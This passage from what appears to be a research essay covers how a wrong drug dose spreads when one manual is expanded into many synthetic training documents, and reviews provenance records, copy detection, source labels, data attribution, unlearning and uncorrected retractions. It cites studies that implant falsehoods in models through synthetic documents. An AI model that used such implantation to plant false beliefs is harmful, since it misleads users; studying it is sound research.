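The first stage combined definitions, which linked an alias to a person, with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers, and those with the other contradicted them. The text didn't explain the tags, but a model could predict the answers better by relying on the first kind of definition and ignoring the second.

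In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered more in line with the definitions that carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage favored them. It had learned in the first stage which kind of document was useful, and this changed what it learned from later ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and with smaller training batches.

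This seems to conflict with the finding that adding or removing marks of credibility hardly changed how strongly models came to believe an implanted falsehood. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on answers that revealed which tag was reliable, whereas nothing in the credibility test's data rewarded the model for doubting any document. The model may have learned in pretraining that some institutions are more reliable than others, but that association is much weaker than a tag that is always right. Tens of thousands of documents may also be enough to teach a claim even if the model learns less from each one.

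Reliability tags wouldn't solve the dosing manual's problem. The manual is right about most drugs, so a model that learned to trust its tag would learn all of its doses more readily, including the wrong 50 mg dose. A tag recording the manual's exact reliability would be better, but the model would still have to work out that 100 documents with the same tag are one report. The experiment did not test whether a model can learn this kind of dependence between documents. To learn it, a model would probably need examples in which many documents from one source turned out to be no more trustworthy than a single one.

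Reading skill still helps when an assistant looks up sources before answering, because the reports are then back in one prompt. An assistant like Claude Opus 5.5 might give the 100 handouts the weight of one if they name the manual.

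## Using provenance records before and during training

The assistant's training text doesn't show that 100 handouts came from one page, but the developer knows this because it made them. A developer could keep this information in a provenance record and use it when checking the manual, mixing the training data, writing the training text, and training the model's confidence.

### What a record contains

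A usable record for the dose in one of the handouts might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Root | The dosing manual, with its edition |
| Passage | The drug's row in the dosing table |
| Claim | The daily dose for adults with normal kidney function is 50 mg |
| Rewriter | The model's name and version |
| Prompt | The template for nurses' handouts |
| Date | When the manual came out, and when the rewriter wrote the handout |
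| Checked against the passage | Yes, supported |
| Checked against other roots | No |

The last two entries have to stay separate, because a single field saying "verified" would hide the fact that nobody has checked the manual.

The record describes a claim rather than a whole document because one document can draw on several sources. A quiz that takes one answer from each of two manuals has two roots. If a developer expands documents that a model wrote, each new document should inherit the roots of its parents. A summary of ten handouts based on the same page still has one root.

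AFCS, the method that splits Wikipedia into single facts, already stores each fact's value and the words that support it, so much of this record takes little work to produce.

### Checking the manual against other sources

The error is easiest to fix before expansion, when it is still one line in one book. The developer could compare all 500 doses with a second manual and ask a pharmacist to check any that differ.

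Suppose 2% of the doses in each manual are wrong, the errors are independent, and each drug has ten plausible wrong doses. The chance that both manuals print the same wrong dose for a drug is 0.02²/10, or 1 in 25,000. The manuals would differ on roughly 20 drugs, which would almost certainly include all ten of the first manual's errors. But if 80% of the second manual's entries had been copied from the first, the manuals would differ on only about four drugs. Eight of the ten errors would appear in both manuals and look confirmed.

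The developer therefore needs to know whether the manuals are separate roots. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to estimate this from the contents alone. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake. The studies of misprints in scientific citations relied on the same idea.

Let ε be the error rate, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the probability that a copier copies a given value instead of finding it independently. By Bayes' rule, each comparison multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other:

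| The two sources give | Factor | With ε = 0.02, n = 10, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.016 |
| The same wrong value | (cn + ε − cε)/ε | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

With these numbers, one shared wrong dose is as much evidence of copying as 370 shared correct ones.

In an example from Dong and colleagues, five sources list the affiliations of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all of them. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copied from it, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. The last three sources share false values, which suggests copying, while the first two share only true ones. Ignoring the copies fixes two of the three mistakes, and giving more weight to accurate sources fixes the other. A method that estimated accuracy without checking for copying would rate the third and fourth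 sources highest, because they match the majority that the copying produced.

Detecting copying requires knowing which values are wrong, and finding the wrong values requires knowing which sources copied, so the algorithm alternates between the two estimates. For a manual, a published list of corrections would be a good place to start, since a second manual that repeats several known errors is probably not an independent source. If neither manual has any known errors, their agreement is very weak evidence about whether one copied the other.

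It is also hard to tell from a single snapshot which source copied the other. One clue is that a copier's own entries may be much more or less accurate than those it shares with the other source. The direction of copying hardly matters for counting roots, though.

Asking a second language model whether 50 mg looks right is much quicker than finding another manual, but it may not be an independent check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

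Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the best available model from another company therefore doesn't eliminate shared errors. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, models less accurate than the grader scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

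Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both answer a mislabeled question correctly would be counted as sharing an error. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 33% and 60%.

A model is more useful as a checker when it compares the manual with passages from other sources instead of relying on memory. The record should then name the root used for the comparison, and a second model's agreement does not count as a root.

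### Weighting documents by root

If nobody finds the error, the developer can still stop the manual from outvoting everything else. One way is to multiply each document's loss by 1/k, where k is the number of training documents with the same root. The manual and its 100 rewrites each get a weight of 1/101, so their combined weight is 1. With four correct sources that appear once each, the probability that minimizes the loss is

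(101 × 1/101) / (101 × 1/101 + 4) = 1/5.

The wrong dose falls from 96% back to 20%, its share before expansion. Capping the number of documents per root is simpler but cruder. A cap of ten leaves the wrong dose at 10/14, or 71%, and only a cap of one brings it down to 20%.

Weighting removes the double counting, but it doesn't make the model's confidence correct. If the five sources are independent manuals, the original 20% was already too high. And if the faulty manual is the only source for the drug, its dose has a 100% share whatever weight it is given.

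The bigger problem is that the weight also applies to the correct doses. The developer expanded the manual because one exposure wasn't enough to teach the model 500 doses. At a weight of 1/101, all the rewrites together influence the model about as much as a single page, so much of the gain in recall could disappear.

Some of the benefit of varied rewrites might survive at a very low weight, because varied wording helps in ways that extra exposure doesn't. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to name the document that an answer came from. Repeating the same text raised a model's success from 27.0% to 74.6% when it saw the full document, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had to name the source of its own answer. Training on varied questions and answers about the documents raised success on the second task to 54.2%. These tests measured memory for sources,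 not the effect of weight, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether varied rewrites still help at a very low weight.

Expanding the four correct sources as well would avoid the trade-off. The drug's dose would appear 505 times in the training data, enough for the model to learn it, and the wrong figure would keep its 20% share. This requires generating five times as much text, and the developer has to find the other sources first.

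The weights also depend on how independent the documents are. When a source copies from one other source, Dong and colleagues give each of its values a vote of 1 − c, where c is the probability that the value was copied, because the copier may have found it independently. For faithful rewrites, c is almost exactly 1. A developer who assumed 0.8 would give 100 rewrites a total of 20 votes, in addition to the manual's own. Where separate manuals partly depend on each other, their combined weight should equal the effective number of independent sources.

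There is little direct evidence for any of this. The closest test is the simulated news stream described earlier, in which removing copies made little difference, though replaying accepted claims partly defeated the purpose of removing them.

### Naming the source in the training text

Weighting happens outside the text, so the model never learns which source the text came from. A developer could instead name the source in every rewrite, either to teach the model to cite its sources or as a label before the text.

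Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to cite the documents it had learned from. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one an identifier. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations and tested it on questions from the other half.

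When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. A single identifier at the start or end of the document worked poorly, apparently because the model associated it with the whole document rather than with individual facts. An identifier at the end did work if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

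Real documents are harder. *Cite Pretrain* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, along with newly written fictional documents. With the title at the end of each passage, only 2.4% of the model's citations were correct for questions about the papers, and the share was the same for questions about the fictional documents. Training on generated questions and answers that named the source raised these figures to 32.6% and 24.4%. Synthetic expansion is therefore a good way to teach a model its sources, as long as the rewriter keeps the title in the text.

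A model can answer accurately without having this ability. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers but cited none of them correctly.

For the dosing assistant, all 100 rewrites should carry the manual's title rather than identifiers of their own. A nurse who asked for the source of the 50 mg dose might then get the name of one manual and could look for another. But the best citation rates here are still well below half on most tasks, and neither study tested many documents derived from the same source. Khalifa and colleagues allowed each fact to appear in only one original document.

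Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the second version in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

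Random strings worked as well as the domain names, so the benefit doesn't show that the model had learned which sites to trust. Gao and colleagues conclude that the label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. They leave open the possibility that the model might still learn from the text which groups are useful.

Grouping is part of what the dosing assistant needs, but a model can recognize a group without counting it once. If it matches frequencies, its answer to an unlabeled question is an average over sources:

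P(50 mg) = Σ P(source) × P(50 mg | source).

The manual's label is on 101 of the 105 documents, and all 101 give 50 mg, so the figure for that dose is still 96%. But adding another source's label to the prompt should make the model lean towards 5 mg.

Source labels in the prompt can have a sizable effect on accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the model scored 54.7% on commonsense questions with no address in the prompt, 60.9% when the questions followed a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when they followed the address of a notoriously offensive message board. An invented address also improved results, so a label can help even if its source doesn't exist.

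Other tests of labels give mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, but that quality scores and broad labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues had found topics about as useful as addresses, perhaps because their topic labels were more specific. The result for quality scores suggests that marking a document as doubtful may not make a model discount it, although the study measured learning speed and not how much the model relied on each document.

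*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at inferring context from a short text, and a nurse's one-line question is a short text.

A label could also state the manual's reliability as a number. The earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags suggests that models can learn differences in reliability from examples, but they may not use a stated number correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with another predictor's answer and stated accuracy. An accuracy of 25%, which is chance with four options, should leave a model's answer unchanged, and 0% should push it away from the suggestion. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when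 it was 5%.

### Training the model to express doubt

All of these methods try to influence confidence indirectly. A developer can also train it directly, by showing the model how sure to sound.

SYNTH does some of this, through the certainty markers in its reasoning traces and the fifth of its examples that refuse, correct the user or hedge. In *It's All Training*, the developers asked the finished models about subjects from the seed articles and compared answers whose traces had mostly certain markers with those whose traces had mostly uncertain ones. The table shows the share of claims that the source article supported:

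| Model size (parameters) | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13.2 billion | 50% | 41% |

The markers are somewhat informative in all but the smallest model, and even that model made fewer claims when it was unsure (10.6 per subject instead of 11.7). Removing the traces from training lowered the 594-million-parameter model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 42.6% to 33.5%, while its factual recall hardly changed. That comparison used one training run for each version.

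A difference of 4 to 10 points is modest. The score measures agreement with the seed article, so it can't show how the models mark inherited errors.

A provenance record could give the rewriter a better basis for choosing markers. The rewriter could use the uncertain marker for every claim with one root and no outside check, and the certain marker only when separate roots agree. Expansion would then repeat the uncertainty 100 times along with the dose. This is only a proposal, and it may not work, since warnings at the top of synthetic documents did little to stop models from believing plausible falsehoods. But those warnings were separate from the claims. A marker inside the answer is part of what the model learns to write, so it may have more effect on how sure the model sounds.

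### Latent Quotient Evidence Training

The most direct attempt to train confidence on provenance is Latent Quotient Evidence Training, from Huang and colleagues' *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. The model reads a set of reports about a yes-or-no question, along with a prior probability, each source's past record, and a note of which earlier reports each report cites.

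In one example, the prior probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, checks the valve and finds it open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it. Ava's observation multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the probability to about 85%, and Cleo's report should leave that unchanged. A reader who treated Cleo's report as another observation of the same quality would get about 94%.

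For a set of reports T, let E(T) be the set of distinct roots behind them that bear on the question. Two sets of reports with the same roots belong to the same class, and the right answer is the same for the whole class. ("Quotient" is the mathematical term for a collection of such classes.)

The researchers generated families of matched examples, with 14 versions of each question. Let z be the model's log odds for "yes" and t the correct log odds from Bayes' rule. Training penalizes departures from these rules:

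- **Invariance:** adding only relays should leave z unchanged. The same goes for an observation that is irrelevant to the question.
- **Update:** a new root should change z by the same amount whether or not relays came before it. That is, z(base + relays + new) − z(base + relays) should equal t(base + new) − t(base).
- **Order:** reversing the order of two new observations should leave z unchanged.

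The full loss is

task loss + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order,

where the task loss compares the model's probability with the correct one on seven of the versions. The update term is necessary because a model could satisfy the invariance rule by ignoring every report after the first.

The researchers trained two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and compared them with copies trained on the task loss alone. The tests covered unfamiliar subjects, longer chains of relays, new patterns of citation, new wording and new numbers. Errors are in log odds:

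| Measure | Qwen, task loss only | Qwen, full method | Phi, task loss only | Phi, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The first error fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi, and the drift fell by 91% and 89%. A model that starts at 50% and drifts by 1.01 ends at 73% (or 27%) after eight reports that contain no new evidence. With the full method, it would end within about two points of 50%. Each relay in this test quoted the model's previous score, so the task-only models were partly responding to their own earlier scores.

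Models trained with the full method still responded to new evidence. In one comparison, two reports had the same author and result, but one was a copy and the other a new measurement. Qwen's response to this difference was 3% of the correct size with the task loss alone and 78% with the full method. For Phi, it rose from 7% to 77%. The task-only models barely distinguished copies from new evidence, even though the prompt identified which was which and their training had included correct probabilities.

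Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which more confident answers led people to repeat the model's report more often. After three rounds, drift and the other errors were 65% to 91% lower with the full method.

The gains were much smaller when the prior probabilities and source records contained unfamiliar numbers. The error in response to new evidence then fell by only 11% and 14%, and the models' probabilities became slightly less accurate overall. Part of the benefit may come from extra examples, since the full method used 13 versions of each question in training and the task loss used seven.

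The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the lineage, and it was always correct. A model that follows an incorrect record will count evidence twice if the record presents a relay as a new observation, and discard evidence if it presents a new observation as a relay. Huang and colleagues describe both failures but didn't test how much damage they do. The questions were also artificial, and the score came from a forced choice between "yes" and "no", not from a stated confidence.

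The method also works only on reports in the prompt, so it could help an assistant that looks up the 100 handouts and finds a record attached to each. For an assistant that answers from memory, a developer could use the records to set targets for stated confidence. The target for a dose whose only source is a manual with a 2% error rate would be 98%, no matter how many rewrites the model had trained on. Nobody appears to have tried this on expanded data.

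### Sources that the record leaves out

A record's root is only the point where someone stopped tracing. The manual's editors may have taken the 50 mg dose from an older reference book, in which case the manual is a descendant too. If a second manual's dose came from the same book, checking one manual against the other would seem to confirm the misprinted dose. The two records would list different roots, and both would be accurate but incomplete, because neither traces the dose back to the book.

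Copy detection can sometimes expose a hidden common source, because the two manuals will share other mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that their algorithm remained accurate on artificial data with such sources. But the algorithm needs some sources that don't share the error. When every available book gives 50 mg, it treats 50 mg as the true value, and the agreement no longer suggests copying.

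The record also leaves out what the rewriter learned in pretraining. Suppose a handout adds that patients should take the drug with food, which the manual doesn't mention. The claim came from the rewriter's pretraining data, but nobody can say from which document. Comparing each claim in the handout with the manual passage would catch the addition, and the developer could then delete it or list its original source as unknown.

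The comparison can't show what the rewriter's memory contributed to a claim that the page supports. A rewriter that keeps the page's 50 mg figure may have learned nothing about the drug in training, learned the figure independently, or learned it from the same manual. The handout and its record would be the same in all three cases.

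## Finding and correcting an error after training

Suppose a pharmacist notices the missing decimal point a year after the assistant's release, and the manual's publisher issues a correction. The developer has to learn of it, find every descendant of the faulty line, remove or regenerate those documents, and change what the trained model believes. A provenance record helps with some of these steps more than others:

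| Step | What the record contributes |
|---|---|
| Learning of the correction | Only a list of publishers to watch |
| Finding the descendants | A lookup by root and passage |
| Regenerating them | The prompt and rewriter behind each document |
| Changing the model | A list of the documents to counteract |
| Reaching copies outside the company | Nothing |

The lookup finds documents that a search for "50 mg" would miss, such as a leaflet with instructions for patients to take five 10 mg tablets a day, or a quiz that lists 5 mg as a wrong answer. It can't find an answer that a user copied from the assistant onto a website, where another developer may collect it as training text.

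### Corrections that never arrive

Errors often remain in training data even after official corrections are published. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched a collection of EU law that developers use to train legal models. Of the 2,082 officially corrected errors that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) remained uncorrected. For example, the French text of one directive requires people to keep certain records for at least one year instead of the corrected two. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it leaves only 20 errors.

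Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected, without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one of them, 45% gave the erroneous version (95% interval 31% to 60%), about what guessing would produce. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know."

The study doesn't show that the wrong answers came from this collection. A model trained on the legal texts was no more prone to the errors than the model it was built from. An AI model also did nearly all the reading and judging, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool.

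When the same models saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time. When both versions were dated and the correction was labeled, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. That test was easy because the label nearly reveals the answer, but the result suggests that the developer could quickly repair the assistant by putting the dated correction in the prompt whenever a user asks about the drug.

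Putting a correction in the prompt may not work in every system. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) studied systems that process information in advance and reuse the result. These systems repeated outdated facts on most test items, even when the prompt included the correction. Updates worked much better when they named the question they answered, but the systems adopted false updates worded this way nearly as readily as true ones.

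### Searching for the same words

A developer without records has to work backwards from the assistant's answer, for example by looking for passages it shares with the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

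OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows each one. To check an answer, it takes the text from each position in the answer onwards and finds where that text would fall in the index. The closest match must be one of the two neighboring entries, so a single lookup finds the longest passage starting at that position that the answer shares with the training data. OLMoTrace keeps the longest and most unusual passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

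Rewriting breaks up the shared passages. If the assistant says "adults should take 50 mg once a day" and no handout contains that sentence, the search may find only fragments like "once a day", which also occur in documents about other drugs. The drug's name could still lead to some of the handouts, but the system lists only ten documents per passage, so it wouldn't list all 100. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

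*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace outperformed a rival method on seven-token passages. But on passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source, because every renamed variable interrupts the match.

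Searching by meaning works better. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and reworded versions of them. They then asked the models questions and tested how often various methods ranked any version of each answer's source article among their top ten documents. On plainly worded questions, the best existing search method for each model succeeded 56% of the time, and a ranking model trained for the task succeeded 77% of the time. On indirectly worded questions, the rates fell to 12% and 18%.

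A method based on word overlap found almost nothing in the two larger models for which the paper gives full results, partly because it compared a short answer with a whole article. That comparison would give a low score even without paraphrasing.

A developer with provenance records needs to find only one version of the handout, because its record leads to the root and from there to the other 99. Without records, the developer has only the text, which is a poor guide to its source. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) reports 98.7% accuracy in identifying which model had written a passage about financial risk, but 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style.

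### Estimating each document's influence

The other way to trace an answer is to estimate how it would change if a document had been left out of training. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a study of synthetic speech data, distinguishes how a training item was generated from how it affected a model. A provenance record covers only the first, and influence estimates are an attempt to measure the second.

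Measuring influence exactly would require retraining the model, so researchers approximate it with gradients, which describe how a text would push the model's parameters. The usual estimate of the influence of document d on answer q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The score is high when the document and the answer push the parameters in similar directions. The two texts don't need to share any wording, which should make the method suitable for paraphrases. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable for trillions of training tokens, however.

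Expansion creates a further difficulty because each wrong document has almost no influence by itself, although together they determine the answer. In the earlier example, with 101 wrong statements and four correct ones, frequency matching gives the wrong dose a probability of 96.19%. Removing one of the rewrites would lower that to 96.15%, while removing all 101 wrong documents would lower it to zero.

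In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the estimates also got worse with repetition. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact. In one task, they compared each method's highest-ranked documents with the true sources. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered fell from about 90% to below 10% for a method called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for another, EK-FAC.

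One cause is the factor 1 − p, which also makes later rewrites change a model less than earlier ones. Once the assistant has learned the dose, the "50 mg" in each handout produces almost no gradient, far less than the rest of the handout. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of sources recovered rose from 1% to 100%. Across the whole benchmark, the average gain was 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

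Ordinary keyword search did well on the same benchmark because the invented facts used distinctive words. Many drug names are just as distinctive, so a developer without records should probably start by searching for the name and reading the results.

### Removing what the model learned

Deleting the documents doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. Retraining without them would, but it costs far too much for one wrong dose, so researchers have developed cheaper approximations called unlearning. Corrective unlearning is for cases where the developer has identified only some of the wrong training data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods degrade rapidly when developers have found less than 80% of the bad data.

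Even full retraining corrects the error only if the developer finds nearly all the wrong statements. If the developer finds 81 of the 101 and retrains without them, the remaining 20 still outnumber the four correct ones, and the model still gives the wrong dose a probability of 83%. The developer would have to find 98 to put the wrong dose in the minority. A provenance record could identify that many, but a search by wording or meaning probably couldn't.

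Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested unlearning on data that resembles an error repeated through synthetic expansion. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, and each false fact appeared about 60 times. The researchers trained models on the passages and then tried to restore the models' earlier knowledge.

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the bad documents, made models forget the false facts but often didn't restore the true ones. A method related to preference training usually did both. Models were more likely to recover facts they had originally held with high confidence. Surrounding the false facts with unrelated true ones made the training more damaging and unlearning less effective. A developer whose 100 handouts each contain one wrong number among many correct statements could face both problems.

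A more effective method uses a saved copy of the model from before it saw the bad documents. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, train this copy on the bad documents, record how its parameters change, and subtract a multiple α of that change from the final model:

θ(corrected) = θ(final) − α[θ(copy after) − θ(copy before)].

On questions from the RESTOR benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8% without the false passages and 44.3% after training on them. Subtraction raised the score to 64.0%, while the best other method reached 49.2%. With OLMo 2 7B, even a copy saved about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

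The method needs the exact bad documents and a copy of the model from before it was trained on them, so a provenance record should also show when each document entered training. The repair may not last. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which unlearned knowledge returned after finetuning on unrelated, harmless data. The developer should therefore ask the assistant about the dose again after every update.

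### Training on the corrected page

Successful unlearning produces roughly the model that would have existed without the bad documents. If the manual was the only source on the drug, that model contains no information about the dose. To add the correct dose of 5 mg, the developer can regenerate the 100 documents from the corrected page and train the model further on them.

This kind of training can teach new facts well. In *PASTA* (2026), combining paraphrased documents with self-training raised a model's accuracy on previously unknown facts from 2% to as much as 82%. The training doesn't have to harm older knowledge, either. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on text from after their knowledge cutoffs, and five of them also became more accurate on questions about earlier events.

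Neither result involves replacing a falsehood that a model learned from 100 consistent documents. Synthetic document finetuning can override a model's correct knowledge, so it can presumably override an error too, but how many corrected documents this would take is unknown. Adding corrected documents isn't enough for a future model trained from scratch, because if the developer leaves the old documents in the data, 101 of 205 statements will still be wrong.

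After correcting a dose, the developer should test the assistant on answers that depend on the dose as well as on the dose itself. An assistant that says the dose is 5 mg but still recommends five 10 mg tablets a day has learned only part of the correction.

### Retracted papers

Journals can formally retract a paper, but researchers who cite it afterwards often ignore the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a large analysis of biomedical articles in which Hsiao and Schneider found that only 5.4% of passages citing a retracted paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. The other 94.6% gave readers no warning, though some may have cited the paper only in passing, without relying on its findings.

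In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one of these late citations, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Papers that had been cited often before retraction generally lost a larger share of their later citations, so correcting an obscure finding may have the least effect.

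Retracted results also appear in the sources that developers expand. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a study of 1,181 such citations. Just over a quarter of the citations noted the retraction. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

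Models trained on such data often fail to identify retracted articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They wrongly classified very few of 34,070 other articles as retracted, but a model that always answered "not retracted" would have made no such errors. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up retractions.

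This test measures whether models can identify whether a paper has been retracted. It doesn't measure how often they use a retracted finding to answer a question, which would matter more to a patient.

### Tracing single claims

Some proposals would make the origin of every claim easy to look up, whoever published it. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, outlines a system that splits documents into single claims, traces each claim's citations back to the original data, and estimates the likely connections where citations are missing. The system scores the reliability of each link, checks for circular citations, and stores the results in public databases. AI answers without sources would count as weak evidence, which might encourage developers to make them traceable.

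Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but it expects errors to accumulate when language models work on each other's output, and it expects full coverage to be expensive. For a related tool, it estimates that having a good model check and annotate a tweet would cost roughly $0.01 to $0.10. If tracing a claim cost the same, tracing the manual's 500 doses would cost $5 to $50, and tracing the 312.7 million facts that AFCS extracted from Wikipedia would cost $3 million to $31 million. A system like this is also most useful once it covers a lot of text, so early versions may attract few users.

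Nanopublications are an existing format for the same purpose. Each one contains a single machine-readable claim and records where the claim came from, who published it, and when.

All such systems have to decide when two sentences make the same claim. "Take 50 mg a day" and "take five 10 mg tablets a day" give the same dose in different words. "50 mg a day for adults with normal kidney function" shares most of its words with "50 mg a day" but is a narrower claim. If the system matches too strictly, it counts 100 rewrites of one claim as 100 separate claims, which hides their common origin. If it matches too loosely, it attaches evidence for the narrow claim to the broad one, the mistake authors made when citing Porter and Jick's letter.

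Nanopublications reduce the ambiguity by using standard identifiers for things like drugs and doses, but someone still has to turn each sentence into identifiers correctly. A small error rate could hide important evidence. In Greenberg's network of 675 citations, a system that misread 5% would get about 34 wrong, more than the 21 citations critical of the claim.

### What the law makes developers disclose

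In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, they must state whether they generated such data for training, what type of data it was, and which models produced it. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must give the datasets' sources or owners and say whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to explain what the synthetic data was for.

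Neither law requires a developer to link synthetic documents to their seed sources or to say how many documents it generated from each source. An outsider might learn that a company used the dosing manual and generated synthetic text, but not that it turned one page into 100 documents.

If the publisher has already corrected an error, the outsider can ask the assistant for the dose, as Gracia did with EU law. An error that nobody has noticed is much harder to find, because the outsider would have to know which manual to check and then compare it with independent sources.
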